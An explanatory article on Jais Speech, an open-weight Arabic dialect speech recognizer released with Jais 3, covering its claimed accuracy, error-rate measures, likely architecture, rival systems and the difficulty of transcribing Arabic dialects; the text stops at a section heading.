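# Jais Speech: Arabic Dialect Speech Recognition in Jais 3

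## What Jais Speech is and what a reader needs to know first

Jais Speech is an open-weight model for Arabic automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded speech into written text. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run them under its licence. Two organisations in Abu Dhabi released Jais Speech on 15 October 2026: the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), and Inception42, a company in the technology group G42. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, published the announcement that day. A longer version in Gulf News adds that the American chip maker Cerebras Systems collaborated on Jais 3, the release that includes Jais Speech, but does not say whether Cerebras worked on the speech model.

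The rest of Jais 3 consists of six language models, which read and write text. They have 0.9, 3.7, 7, 32, 36 and 375 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). IFM and its partners adapted them from K2 Horizon, IFM's open model family. Earlier generations of Jais worked mainly with text, and Richard Morton, IFM's executive director, presented speech as one of two ways Jais 3 extends them. Developers can download the language models and Jais Speech from Hugging Face, a website where AI developers publish models.

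According to IFM and Inception42, Jais Speech transcribes Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of writing and news, and the dialects of 19 Arab countries. When speakers switch between Arabic and English or French, which linguists call code-switching, it keeps the foreign words in their original script. The two organizations say it also identifies the dialect and can add the vowel marks that ordinary Arabic writing leaves out. When it is connected to a Jais 3 language model, users can give the model spoken instructions in Arabic or English.

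Haonan Li, a senior research scientist at IFM, described a use of that last ability in written answers for Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's new Arabic AI can understand dialects, retain English terms* (2026). A government employee comes out of a meeting held in Emirati Arabic and asks Jais 3 to transcribe it, pick out the decisions, assign the tasks and prepare a presentation. The recognizer runs first, and the language model works only from its transcript. In *Sada-ASR*, a paper on a competing recognizer from the Dubai company EchoNova, Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026) point out that if an automated telephone agent mistranscribes the caller's dialect, the error occurs before its other parts have done anything, and the caller can't correct the transcript because they never see it.

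IFM and Inception42 claim that Jais Speech has "the lowest average word and character error rates of any model compared", including commercial services. (The mention of commercial services appears in Gulf News but not in WAM or The National.) Because the claim is about an average, a rival could still do better on a particular dialect or set of recordings. The claim also covers only the systems that IFM chose to compare.

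### The two names

Press reports call the model "Jais Speech". On Hugging Face it is listed as IFM/Jais-ASR, and its model card, the developer's documentation page, is titled "Introducing Jais-ASR: Arabic speech recognition for every dialect". It is a safe inference that these are the same model. IFM published both. Khaled and colleagues consulted the card on 16 October 2026, the day after the announcement, and ran the model on their own hardware on 15 and 16 October. *Jais 3* (2026), the Jais Team's technical report on the release, lists the Hugging Face name in its table of released artifacts as the "speech front end" of Jais 3, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and together with software named JaisVoice. The table lists no other speech model.

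Khaled and colleagues also reproduce IFM's accuracy figures from the model card. In those figures, the model's average word error rate is 22.85%, slightly lower than that of two commercial services, Speechmatics Melia 1 (23.51%) and ElevenLabs Scribe v2 (24.54%).

### Written Arabic and spoken Arabic

Arabic speakers write in one variety of the language and talk in another, which linguists call diglossia. They use Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) for books, news, official documents and formal speeches, and the dialect of their region for everyday conversation: Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine (Syria, Lebanon and their neighbours), Maghrebi (North Africa west of Egypt) or others. Dialects also vary within these regions. In MBZUAI's *How dialectal pretraining improves Arabic automatic speech recognition*, one researcher remarks that the dialect varies from one emirate to another within the UAE.

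The dialects differ from MSA and from each other in vocabulary, sounds and word forms. Albeladi (2026) gives these differences as the reason Arabic is unusually hard for speech recognition. Some differences are small. "Like" is *mithl* in MSA and *mitl* in Lebanese, which differ by one letter in Arabic script, and "we" is *nahnu* in MSA and *nihna* in Lebanese. Other everyday dialect words have no obvious relative in MSA.

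A speech recognizer learns from recordings paired with transcripts which sounds match which written words, and which words tend to follow others. If the recordings are mostly of newsreaders and formal interviews, the model won't have learned many dialect words or pronunciations. When it encounters one of these, it writes the most likely word it has learned, which is often a Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) word. The transcript can be correct Arabic but differ from what the person said, so the error is hard to spot without the recording.

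More training on dialect is the obvious remedy, but the material is scarce. Khaled and colleagues explain that recordings of dialect are easier to find than accurate transcripts, and that the text accompanying audio on the web is often unreliable. Making new transcripts requires people who speak each dialect. Because the dialects have no standard spelling, two careful transcribers can write the same word differently and both be right. The model therefore learns from inconsistent examples, and in testing it can be marked wrong for using an acceptable spelling that differs from the one in the transcript.

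The published evidence fits this account. MBZUAI's article refers to earlier studies in which models trained on MSA did well on MSA. Djanibekov, Toyin and colleagues found in *Dialectal Coverage And Generalization in Arabic Speech Recognition* that existing recognizers mainly cover MSA and a few dialects with plenty of data, and do worse on the many other spoken varieties. They add that switching into English or French, which is common in much of the Arab world, is also difficult for models trained only on Arabic. Li told Khaleej Times that "dialects remain the hardest frontier for every model." When Khaled and colleagues tested twelve current systems, including Jais Speech, on MSA and eight dialects, every system made more errors on every dialect than on MSA. The recordings differed between varieties, which may account for some of the gap, but dialect probably explains most of it because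 the pattern held for all twelve systems and all eight dialects.

### Word error rate and character error rate

To score a recognizer, testers compare its output with a reference transcript, the text that a human wrote for the same recording. A program aligns the two texts in whatever way requires the fewest corrections, and then counts three kinds of error. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one. A deletion (D) is a reference word that the output lacks, and an insertion (I) is an output word with no counterpart in the reference. With N for the number of words in the reference, the word error rate (WER) is

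$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

and lower is better. Take the five-word reference "book me a table tonight", and suppose that the recognizer writes "look me table tonight". It has substituted one word ("look" for "book") and deleted one ("a"), so the WER is (1 + 1 + 0) / 5, or 40%.

The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. The reference in the example has 19 letters, not counting spaces. The output has one wrong letter and one missing letter, so the CER is 2 / 19, or about 11%. The WER is higher, at 40%, because it counts a whole word as wrong even if only one letter is. This matters a good deal in Arabic. If a speaker says Lebanese *mitl* and the recognizer writes MSA *mithl*, the whole word counts as an error in WER, but only one of its three letters is wrong, since Arabic script leaves out the short vowel.

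The two measures can therefore rank systems differently. On Lebanese recordings, Khaled and colleagues measured a WER of 24.96% for their own Sada-ASR and 23.05% for Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2, but Sada-ASR had the lower CER, at 10.86% against 11.76%. This is partly because Sada-ASR tends to write Lebanese words in their MSA forms, and each of these substitutions counts as a whole-word error but changes few letters.

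A total also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes it includes. On those recordings, the two systems had almost equal substitution rates, at 16.71% and 16.56% of the reference words. Sada-ASR dropped more words (7.06% against 4.45%), while Microsoft's system added more (2.04% against 1.19%). Neither measure accounts for meaning, so dropping the word "not" from a sentence raises WER exactly as much as dropping a repeated "the".

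WER can exceed 100%, because nothing limits the number of insertions. If the reference is "yes please" and the recognizer writes six words, none of them right, it has made two substitutions and four insertions. Six errors over two reference words give a WER of 300%. Recognizers do sometimes produce far too many words, typically by repeating a phrase. In the test by Khaled and colleagues, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 produced 53,597 transcripts, of which 131 were longer than 50 words and more than five times the length of the reference. Because insertions count as errors, 100% minus the WER equals the share of words a system got right only if it inserted nothing.

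### What the 24 benchmarks test

IFM and Inception42 also announced that they had evaluated "the models" on an audited suite of 24 Arabic benchmarks, which they released to the public. This suite does not appear to have tested Jais Speech. The technical report's evaluation chapter covers the six language models, and its Arabic benchmarks are written tasks that involve no recordings, such as school and university exam questions, arithmetic, medicine, Emirati law, Islamic inheritance, poetry and translation. Readers of the Gulf News text could easily take the benchmarks as support for its claim about Jais Speech, which comes two sentences later in the same paragraph.

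The Jais Team's main table of Arabic benchmarks has 25 entries and its audit table has 15 sets, so neither matches the figure of 24. That figure may come from a different way of grouping the benchmarks. Either way, the benchmarks test text.

The audit looked for defective questions and answer keys. The Jais Team collected every question that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly and gave it to three leading models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as independent judges. The team removed a question only if all three found a defect serious enough to prevent a reliable answer or score. This eliminated 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. One translated arithmetic problem, for instance, asks how many letters a child writes when she copies out the alphabet several times. The official answer, 130, assumes the 26 letters of English, but with the 28 letters of Arabic it should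 be 140. Removing defective questions can change scores substantially. The largest Jais 3 model gained 13.72 points on a medical benchmark that lost almost a fifth of its questions in the audit. The audit covered only written questions and their answers, not the reference transcripts used to score speech recognizers.

Two of the text benchmarks resemble functions of Jais Speech and are the easiest to confuse with them. In QADI, a model identifies the dialect of a text, choosing from MSA and ten regional varieties. In the other, it chooses the right vowels for a specified word in a sentence written without vowel marks, from four options with the same spelling. In both, the model starts from correct written text, whereas Jais Speech has to work from sound. The largest Jais 3 language model identified the dialect correctly in 71% of the QADI items, but that figure doesn't show how often Jais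 Speech would recognize the same dialects from a voice.

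## How Jais Speech and its rivals turn sound into Arabic text

The announcement of Jais Speech by IFM and Inception42 gives no parameter count, hours of training audio or data sources. It also doesn't name the model's encoder, the part of a recognizer that turns sound into numerical features. The technical report, *Jais 3*, has chapters on the language models' data, training and evaluation, but none on speech. Three published details are consistent with a model that generates its transcript piece by piece, as a chatbot writes an answer, but don't prove that it works this way. IFM describes Jais Speech as built on K2 Horizon, its family of language models. vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, support it, and its model card recommends particular settings for generating text.

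### From a sound wave to text

Suppose someone in a meeting takes two seconds to say, in Emirati Arabic, *il-mudīr ḥaḍar il-ijtimāʿ* ("the manager attended the meeting"). A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements. Many recognizers, including Sada-ASR and the Audar-ASR models from the company Audar, accept single-channel audio with 16,000 measurements per second, so the two-second clip becomes 32,000 numbers. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026), a study of Saudi and Gulf speech, notes that telephone lines often carry only 8,000 per second. At that rate a recording holds nothing above 4,000 hertz, which removes much of the hiss that separates an *s* from an *f*. Converting the file to the higher rate doesn't restore the lost sound.

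A single measurement carries little information about speech, so the software next computes a log-mel spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. It typically moves a 25-millisecond window along the recording in 10-millisecond steps and measures the energy in 80 or 128 frequency bands at each step. The bands are narrower at low frequencies, roughly as in human hearing. Each step produces one column of the table, called a frame, so two seconds of speech give about 200 frames.

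The encoder is a neural network that processes these frames together and replaces each one with a vector, a new list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding sounds. Neighbouring sounds matter because the vowels in *ḥaḍar* are darker beside the heavy consonant *ḍ* than they would be beside a plain *d*. Encoders usually also shorten the sequence. OpenAI's Whisper halves it, which would leave 100 vectors for this clip.

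The decoder then writes the text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the sound and the tokens already written. If *x* is the encoder's output and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the transcript, the probability of the whole transcript is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

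The decoder adds one token, computes the probabilities again, and continues until it produces a special token that marks the end. Each token requires another run of the decoder, so a vocabulary that splits Arabic into fewer pieces reduces the number of runs. K2 Horizon's vocabulary averages 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, while an older vocabulary from OpenAI averages 4.17. At those rates, the example's three words in Arabic script become five or six tokens with K2 Horizon's vocabulary and twelve or thirteen with OpenAI's.

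Training adjusts the network so that it gives a high probability to each token of a human transcript. Khaled and colleagues trained Sada-ASR on this objective alone. A model trained this way also learns the conventions of its transcripts. Sada-ASR learned to leave out vowel marks, spell numbers as words and write English words in lower-case Latin letters, because its Arabic training transcripts do so.

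Some recognizers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) instead of writing token by token. A CTC model labels every time step of the audio with a written symbol or a blank. A simple program then merges repeated symbols and deletes the blanks, so that "ḥ ḥ – a ḍ ḍ – a r" becomes *ḥaḍar*. The Gemma study left the 305-million-parameter audio encoder of Google's Gemma 4 unchanged and trained a small network of 22.6 million parameters to turn its output into these labels. The transcript can't contain more symbols than there are time steps, so it can't be endless. But the label at one step doesn't depend on the labels chosen before it, so a CTC model makes limited use of which words normally follow which. To compensate, the study adds a separate statistical model of four-word sequences and searches through several candidate transcripts.

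### Encoder-decoders and speech-LLMs

Token-by-token recognizers come in two main designs. In an encoder-decoder, the developer trains both parts for speech recognition. In the other, the developer connects an audio encoder to a large language model (LLM) already trained on text. OpenVoiceOS's *ARK-ASR-3B ONNX*, a converted version of one such recognizer, labels it a "speech-LLM", a convenient name for the design.

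The Canadian company Cohere (2026) released Cohere Transcribe Arabic on 7 July. The model is an encoder-decoder with 2 billion parameters. Its encoder is a Conformer, a network that combines attention, which relates distant parts of a recording, with convolution, which compares neighbouring frames. For each token, the decoder gives every encoder vector a weight that determines how much it draws on that vector. When it writes *ḥaḍar*, for example, the vectors from the middle of the clip should get the highest weights.

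Cohere made the model by further training (fine-tuning) its general recognizer, Cohere Transcribe, on Arabic speech. Others can also fine-tune the Arabic version. *Cohere Jordanian Dialect* retrained all of the Arabic version's parameters for Jordanian speech and changed the output so that it contains no digits.

Sada-ASR is an encoder-decoder too. Its training audio comes from in-house transcription and from the web, and about a third of it is English. Khaled and colleagues filled half of every training pass with English clips by repeating some of them and leaving out part of the Arabic. They added no artificial noise, echo or telephone distortion, which developers often use to prepare a recognizer for poor recordings. This is surprising for a system that answers customer calls, although the training recordings may already contain enough natural noise.

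In a speech-LLM, a small adapter sits between the audio encoder and the language model. The ARK-ASR model has a Whisper-style encoder, an adapter that merges every four vectors into one, and a 3-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba's Qwen family. This adapter would reduce the example clip from 100 vectors to 25. It also makes each vector the same length as the language model's text-token vectors. The language model can then process the 25 vectors as if they were text tokens, and it continues the sequence with the transcript.

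The adapter can be tiny. In *Nawah ASR 50M v1*, a small Arabic model, it converts vectors of 768 numbers into vectors of 512 and accounts for 0.39 million of the model's 157 million parameters. Its developer had earlier attached an image encoder to the language model in the same way, and only had to replace that encoder with a speech encoder.

Audar-ASR is a commercial-scale example. Its larger version, Turbo, has an encoder with 0.32 billion parameters and a language model with 2.03 billion, according to Audar, so the language model contains about 86% of the parameters. Audar trained the system in three stages, first on more than 300,000 hours of dialect speech, then on selected examples for particular dialects, and finally with group relative policy optimization. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs for the same input, and training favours those that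 score above the group's average.

Audar distributes the model in the format of Qwen3-ASR, Alibaba's speech recognizer, so software written for that format can run it. The company says the data and training are its own.

### What the published details reveal about Jais Speech

IFM released K2 Horizon in September 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Its six language models come in the same sizes as the Jais 3 models. IFM trained most of them on about 22 trillion tokens of text. Roughly 7% of that text was multilingual, and Arabic had the second-largest share among the 17 languages in it. All but the smallest model use the same vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. IFM built this vocabulary from a collection that was about a quarter Arabic, which explains why it splits Arabic words into so few tokens.

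The claim that Jais Speech belongs to this family rests on one sentence in Gulf News' *UAE launches Jais 3, Arabic-native AI for speech, writing and agents*, which introduces the six language models and Jais Speech together and then says, "All are built on K2 Horizon". If this is literally true, Jais Speech is a speech-LLM. K2 Horizon models learned from text, so IFM would have had to add an audio encoder and train the combination on speech. But the sentence may be imprecise. In *Jais 3*, the Jais Team derives each of the six language models from the K2 Horizon model of the same size, which leaves no obvious K2 Horizon model as the starting point for Jais Speech.

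Even if the sentence is accurate, it doesn't specify which K2 Horizon model IFM used, and the largest is about 400 times the size of the smallest. It is also unclear whether IFM started from K2 Horizon itself or from a version already adapted to Arabic. The difference could be large, since the adaptation raised the language models' average score on written Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points.

The second detail, support for vLLM and SGLang, is weaker evidence. Both programs run language models efficiently for many users at once, partly by storing intermediate results from earlier tokens so that the model doesn't recompute them at every step. This helps any model that generates text token by token, whether or not it began as a chatbot. vLLM also runs Whisper, which is an encoder-decoder.

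Khaled and colleagues followed Jais Speech's model card and ran it using greedy decoding with a repetition penalty of 1.05. In greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token. Chatbots usually pick at random among the likely tokens, which gives more varied answers. Variety is less useful in transcription, since the speaker normally said one particular thing. The Jais Team avoided forcing greedy decoding on its language models during testing because models that reason at length can get stuck repeating themselves.

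With greedy decoding, the model can't revise a token after choosing it, even if a likely first token leads to an unlikely sentence. Beam search avoids this by keeping several partial transcripts and choosing among them at the end, but it takes more computation. Sada-ASR also uses greedy decoding.

A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that the transcript already contains. Before the model turns scores into probabilities, the standard formula replaces a token's score *z* with

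$$z' = \begin{cases} z / 1.05 & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 1.05\,z & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a token from earlier in the transcript has a score of 12. The penalty lowers it to 11.43, which cuts its odds against any new token by a little under half. A new token scoring 11.6 would now rank above it, but one scoring 11 would still rank below it, so the setting changes only close decisions. That is probably deliberate, because people repeat themselves and tokens such as the article *al-* recur often in ordinary Arabic.

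The penalty makes sense only for a model that uses its earlier output, so it is good evidence that Jais Speech generates text token by token. It doesn't show that the decoder came from a language model, because developers can apply the same penalty to an encoder-decoder such as Whisper.

Jais Speech is more likely to be a speech-LLM than an encoder-decoder, and the main evidence for this is the K2 Horizon sentence. An earlier Arabic recognizer from MBZUAI, *artst_asr_v3_qasr*, does use an encoder-decoder, named SpeechT5, but neither the announcement nor the paper by Khaled and colleagues connects it with Jais Speech.

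### What a language-model decoder gains and risks

Gulf Arabic speakers pronounce the letters *ḍād* and *ẓāʾ* alike, so *ḥaḍar* ("attended") in the example sentence sounds the same as *ḥaẓar* ("banned") and differs from it only in spelling. No encoder can tell the two words apart by sound. The decoder has to rely on the rest of the sentence, where the mention of a manager and a meeting makes "attended" more likely.

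When the decoder reaches this word, it hasn't yet written "the meeting", but the encoder has already processed the whole clip, so the sound of the later word can still influence the choice. This works better when the decoder has learned more Arabic. An encoder-decoder trained only on transcribed speech learns word combinations from those transcripts, and accurate dialect transcripts are scarce. A language model learns from far more text before its developer adds any sound, and that text is more likely to include a rare name, a legal term or the usual spelling of a technical word.

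Training a language model on both Arabic and English also helps with mixed speech. If an Arabic speaker says "report" or "deadline" in English, the model already has tokens for the word and has seen it in many contexts. An Arabic-only model would have to approximate the sound in Arabic letters.

These advantages come with a risk, because a decoder that is good at predicting text can produce a fluent sentence from very little sound. When a cough or a slammed door covers a word, the most probable token may fit the sentence well even though nobody said it. The error then looks like correct Arabic, whereas a weaker decoder might have written a non-word that a reader would notice. Silence is also a risk, because the decoder must output a token at each step until it produces the end token. Khaled and colleagues say they have yet to test Sada-ASR's output on recordings without speech.

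Fluency can also lead a model to replace dialect with formal Arabic. Haonan Li of IFM said in The National's *Talking your language* (2026) that open language models tended to fall back on MSA when his team used them to generate text in Gulf dialects. A recognizer that uses such a model as its decoder could do the same. Encoder-decoders can do this too. Sada-ASR, for example, rewrites some Lebanese words as MSA.

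Repetition loops come from the same dependence on earlier output. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a third occurrence becomes more probable, and each further copy strengthens the pattern. Text models have this problem too. After the main round of instruction training, the Jais 3 language models looped in 13.8% of cases on average. The Jais Team reduced this to 1.2% with a short extra round of training based on preferences between tokens. It is unknown whether Jais Speech went through a similar stage.

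Jais Speech's repetition penalty only partly prevents loops. The standard formula penalizes a token that has appeared fifty times no more than one that has appeared once, so a strong loop can continue. Khaled and colleagues found some long repetitions in its output, but these had little effect on the overall error rate.

Sada-ASR uses stricter limits. The software allows at most three repeats of any sequence of four to eight tokens, and it caps the transcript at 14 tokens per second of audio plus 16, so a two-second clip can produce no more than 44 tokens. These limits stop loops without changing the probabilities of ordinary words, but neither they nor a repetition penalty can prevent a short, fluent invented phrase.

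### How the rival systems compare

The systems that compete with Jais Speech differ in what their developers disclose and what customers can do with them. In the table, a dash marks a detail not given in the Jais Speech announcement or, for the other systems, in the paper by Khaled and colleagues.

| System | Design | Parameters | Licence | Streaming or input length | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
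| Jais Speech | Probably speech-LLM | — | Apache 2.0 | — | Open weights |
| Sada-ASR | Encoder-decoder | — | — | 30-second windows | Part of EchoNova's voice agent |
| Cohere Transcribe Arabic | Encoder-decoder | 2 billion | Apache 2.0 | Files up to 25 MB through the online service | Open weights and online service |
| Audar-ASR V1 | Speech-LLM | 2.35 billion (Turbo), 0.78 billion (Flash) | AudarAI Open License v1.0 (Flash) | 30-second windows; longer audio in chunks or as a stream | Open weights |
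| Falcon-ASR | — | — | — | — | — |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 streaming | — | 0.6 billion | — | Streaming | Open weights |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | About 1.5 billion | Permissive open-source | 30-second windows | Open weights |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | — | — | Commercial service | — | Online service |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | — | — | Commercial service | — | Online service |
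| Speechmatics | — | — | Commercial service | — | Online service |

Falcon-ASR's developers introduced it in a blog post on Hugging Face on 7 October 2026, eight days before the release of Jais Speech.

With open weights, an organization can run the recognizer on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send recordings of confidential meetings to anyone else. Li made a similar point to Khaleej Times about running the Jais 3 models locally, although the newspaper added that the protection depends on the safeguards around the models. With an online service, the customer has to send the audio to the provider, but the provider supplies the hardware and maintains the model.

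Online services also restrict what the customer can change. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 writes numbers as digits and English words in Latin letters, and Khaled and colleagues found no way to turn off either behavior. They also tried specifying the dialect, but two different settings produced identical transcripts of 48 clips from six varieties of Arabic. Developers can alter an open model's decoding, as EchoNova does with its loop limits, or retrain the model, as with the Jordanian version of Cohere's recognizer.

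Some open models come with conditions. Cohere's Arabic model has the same permissive licence as Jais Speech, but users must accept terms on Hugging Face before downloading it. Audar wrote its own licence for Flash. A company planning to build a product on one of these models would need to read the terms, since a licence with "open" in its name can still restrict commercial use.

A model's size affects where it can run. Audar stores each parameter in two bytes, so Turbo needs about 4.7 gigabytes of memory for its parameters and Flash needs about 1.6. Audar offers Flash for live use and for phones and other small devices, though it is somewhat less accurate than Turbo. Jais Speech's memory needs can't be estimated this way without a parameter count.

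A streaming recognizer produces text while the person is still speaking. Khaled and colleagues ran NVIDIA's Nemotron model in its 1.12-second mode, which processes the sound in short successive pieces. A voice assistant needs something like this to respond quickly, but it leaves the recognizer with less context. If the speaker in the example pauses after *ḥaḍar*, a streaming model may have to choose between "attended" and "banned" before it receives the word "meeting", which a model transcribing a finished recording would already have.

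Long recordings cause a different problem. An uncompressed 16-bit recording at 16,000 measurements per second reaches Cohere's 25 MB limit in about 13 minutes, so a customer would have to compress or split an hour-long meeting. Recognizers with 30-second windows would split the meeting regardless of file size. Sada-ASR starts a new window every 28 seconds, so each overlaps the next by two seconds, and an hour would need 129 windows. The model doesn't carry information from one window to the next, so it may spell the same name in two ways.

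### From transcript to action

Jais Speech turns a spoken instruction into text, and one of the six Jais 3 language models then carries out the task, calling other software where necessary. Engineers call such a chain a cascade. EchoNova also uses one, and Khaled and colleagues prefer it to a single speech-to-speech model because they can adapt the recognizer to Arabic dialects on its own and replace the language model without retraining the recognizer. Every intermediate result is also text, which software or a person can check.

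The drawback is that the transcript contains only words. In spoken Arabic, intonation can be the only difference between a question and a statement. If the recognizer leaves out the question mark, the language model may treat "we're moving the launch?" as a decision. The transcript also doesn't show the recognizer's confidence in each word unless the developer passes it on separately.

In Li's example, a government employee asks Jais 3 to turn a meeting in Emirati Arabic into decisions, tasks and a presentation. Every stage of that work would depend on this chain. An hour of speech comes to perhaps 9,000 words, or about 17,000 tokens. Five of the six language models can process 512,000 tokens at once, and the smallest can process 128,000, so any of them can consider the whole meeting together, even if the recognizer had to transcribe it in pieces.

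Assigning tasks also requires knowing who said what. Without speaker labels, a transcript that includes "I'll send it on Sunday" doesn't show who made the promise. IFM and Inception42 did not list speaker labels among the functions of Jais Speech, but other recognizers provide them. *VibeVoice-ASR (Transformers-compatible version)* describes a model that processes up to 60 minutes of audio in one pass and marks the speaker and time of each passage. An organization could add separate software to identify the speakers. JaisVoice, the software that accompanies Jais Speech, may do this, but the announcement doesn't mention it.

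Suppose a participant says *mā wāfagna ʿala l-mīzāniyya*, "we did not approve the budget", and the recognizer misses the short word *mā*. The transcript then reads "we approved the budget", which is also a good sentence. The language model lists the approval among the decisions, assigns the finance team to release the money, and puts the approval on a slide. It makes no mistake of its own at any stage. Because the documents agree with each other, the result looks more reliable than it is.

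If a transcript contains a non-word, or a phrase that makes no sense in context, a language model can often infer what the speaker meant. *Jais 3* reports that native speakers tested an earlier Jais model with deliberately distorted written questions. The model recovered the meaning almost every time, except when the distortion had turned one real word into another. That exception is worrying for speech because recognizers with strong decoders mostly produce real words, even when they make errors such as "banned" for "attended".

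The team responded by training Jais 3 on distorted questions that a careful reader could still understand. It also prepared examples of ambiguous misspellings to teach the model to ask users what they meant, but left them out of the final training run. Both sets imitate typing errors, such as missing dots on letters and words run together. Speech recognizers instead confuse words that sound alike and drop short ones, so the training may help less with transcripts than with typed text. Even a careful human reader would miss a dropped *mā* if nothing else in the transcript contradicted the approval.

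Much of the language models' dialect training text also differs from a transcript. The largest source of dialect in Arabic script that the team lists for continued pretraining is the parallel dialect data, which other language models produced by translating English conversations into Arabic dialects. Such text has few of the false starts, interruptions and half-finished sentences of a real meeting. The team's training tasks for office files used requests in MSA. None of this prevents Jais 3 from working with an Emirati transcript, but combining transcription with document work, as in Li's example, is harder than doing either alone.

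Li told Khaleej Times that the steps Jais 3 completes will depend on the available tools and on "the level of human review required". A reviewer who checks only the presentation can catch a badly worded slide, but can't tell that the budget decision is wrong unless they attended the meeting. A reviewer who checked the decisions against the recording before the language model assigned any tasks would catch the missing *mā*, and could do this fairly quickly if the software linked each decision to its place in the audio.

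## Covering the dialects of 19 countries

IFM and Inception42 say that Jais Speech transcribes "dialects spoken across 19 Arab countries", but they don't name the countries. WAM's *MBZUAI, Inception42 launch Jais 3 Arabic AI models* (2026) repeats the claim without naming them, as do Gulf News, The National and Khaleej Times.

The 19 countries may be all the Arab League members where Arabic is the main everyday language. The League has 22 members, and in three of them (Somalia, Djibouti and the Comoros) most people grow up speaking another language. IFM may instead have counted the countries that appear in its data.

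The news summaries describe narrower coverage. WAM and Gulf News mention Emirati, Gulf and North African Arabic, and The National describes Jais Speech as a model for dialects from the Gulf and North Africa. The six Gulf monarchies and the six countries from Egypt to Mauritania total only 12, so the 19 must include others, presumably Iraq, Yemen, Sudan and the Levantine countries. Definitions of the regions also vary. Djanibekov and colleagues count Iraq and Yemen as Gulf and Sudan as North African, which would leave only the Levant unmentioned.

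Other companies do list the dialects they support. Deepgram's *Nova-3 Model Update* (2026) gives a language code for each Arabic dialect that its recognizer supports, including Chadian, though Chad is not in the Arab League. Customers can check whether their dialect is supported, but the list doesn't show how accurate the transcripts are.

### What it means to cover a dialect

In the weakest sense, a recognizer covers a dialect if its training data included any speech in that dialect, but this is a poor guide to accuracy. Omani and Lebanese each made up less than 2% of the dialect-labelled Arabic audio that Khaled and colleagues used to train Sada-ASR. The model outperformed Microsoft's recognizer by its widest margin on Omani but did worse than Microsoft's on Lebanese.

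In a stronger sense, covering a dialect requires testing the model on it. Khaled and colleagues tested Jais Speech on dialects from eight countries, none of them in the Maghreb. They also had no recordings from Iraq, Sudan or Yemen.

In the most demanding sense, covering a dialect means writing what the speaker said, not the MSA equivalent. Sada-ASR often fails at this in Lebanese. In the test, it wrote MSA *kathīr* for Lebanese *ktīr* ("a lot") 265 times, while Microsoft's system never did. It also wrote *hādhā* for *hayda* ("this") 126 times, against 28 for Microsoft's. Someone who wants formal meeting minutes might not mind, but a court or a subtitler would. Middle East AI News' *Cohere launches high accuracy Arabic transcription model* describes replacing dialect with MSA as a general tendency of existing tools.

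### Sounds, words and grammar

The examples below are in Latin letters, with ʾ for the glottal stop (the catch in the middle of "uh-oh"). The question is addressed to a man.

| Variety | "heart" | "What do you want now?" | "I didn't write" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSA | *qalb* | *mādhā turīdu l-ān* | *lam aktub* |
| Kuwaiti (Gulf) | *galb* | *sh-tabi l-ḥīn* | *mā kitabt* |
| Cairene (Egyptian) | *ʾalb* | *ʿāyiz ē dilwaʾti* | *ma-katabt-ish* |
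| Damascene (Levantine) | *ʾalb* | *shū biddak hallaʾ* | *mā katabt* |
| Moroccan (Maghrebi) | *qelb* | *shnu bghīti dāba* | *ma-ktebt-sh* |

The word for "heart" begins with the letter *qāf*. In MSA this letter is pronounced *q*, like a *k* but further back in the mouth. Most Gulf speakers say *g*, and people in Cairo, Beirut and Damascus use a glottal stop. Moroccans keep the *q* in most words but say *gāl* for "he said". People usually write *qāf* in all these cases, so a recognizer has to learn several sounds for one letter.

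The model also has to learn that the same sound can be written with different letters. When a Kuwaiti says *galb*, it means "heart" and starts with the letter *qāf*. Cairenes pronounce the letter *jīm* as *g*, so when a Cairene says *galb*, it means "bringing" and starts with *jīm*. Within Cairo, *ʾalam* can mean "pen", which is spelled with a *qāf*, or "pain", which is also pronounced with a glottal stop in MSA. A model trained mostly on newsreaders' speech will tend to write "pain".

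Vocabulary causes a different kind of error. None of the four dialect questions in the table shares a word with the MSA version. If the training transcripts lacked Moroccan, the decoder is unlikely to produce *dāba* ("now"), and the nearest MSA word is *dābba*, a beast of burden. The Egyptian and Syrian words for "now" both come from *waqt* ("time"), but its *qāf* has become a glottal stop and the word has fused with those around it.

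Arabic dialects express much of their grammar through short prefixes and endings, which are easy to miss. Egyptians and Moroccans negate a verb by putting *ma-* before it and *-sh* after it, while MSA uses a separate word. Egyptian and Levantine speakers mark the present tense with *b-*, so *baktib* means "I write" in Cairo, but in much of the Gulf it means "I'll write". Sada-ASR sometimes dropped the *y* from Lebanese *biyṣīr* ("he becomes"), which changed the meaning to "I become".

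A language model can misinterpret even a perfect transcript. Moroccan *nekteb* means "I write", but without short vowels it is spelled the same as *naktubu*, which means "we write" in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). A model that processes the text as MSA would attribute the writing to a group instead of the speaker alone.

In one sample transcript from Djanibekov and colleagues, an Egyptian speaker says *yārēt* ("if only"), and the model writes the MSA-like *yālēt*. It also drops the *b-* from *btiktib* ("write") and contracts *inn hiyya* ("that they") to *innaha*. Djanibekov and colleagues call these alternative spellings, which seems too generous, because the model's versions are pronounced differently from what the speaker said and move the sentence towards MSA.

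### Why transcribed dialect speech is scarce

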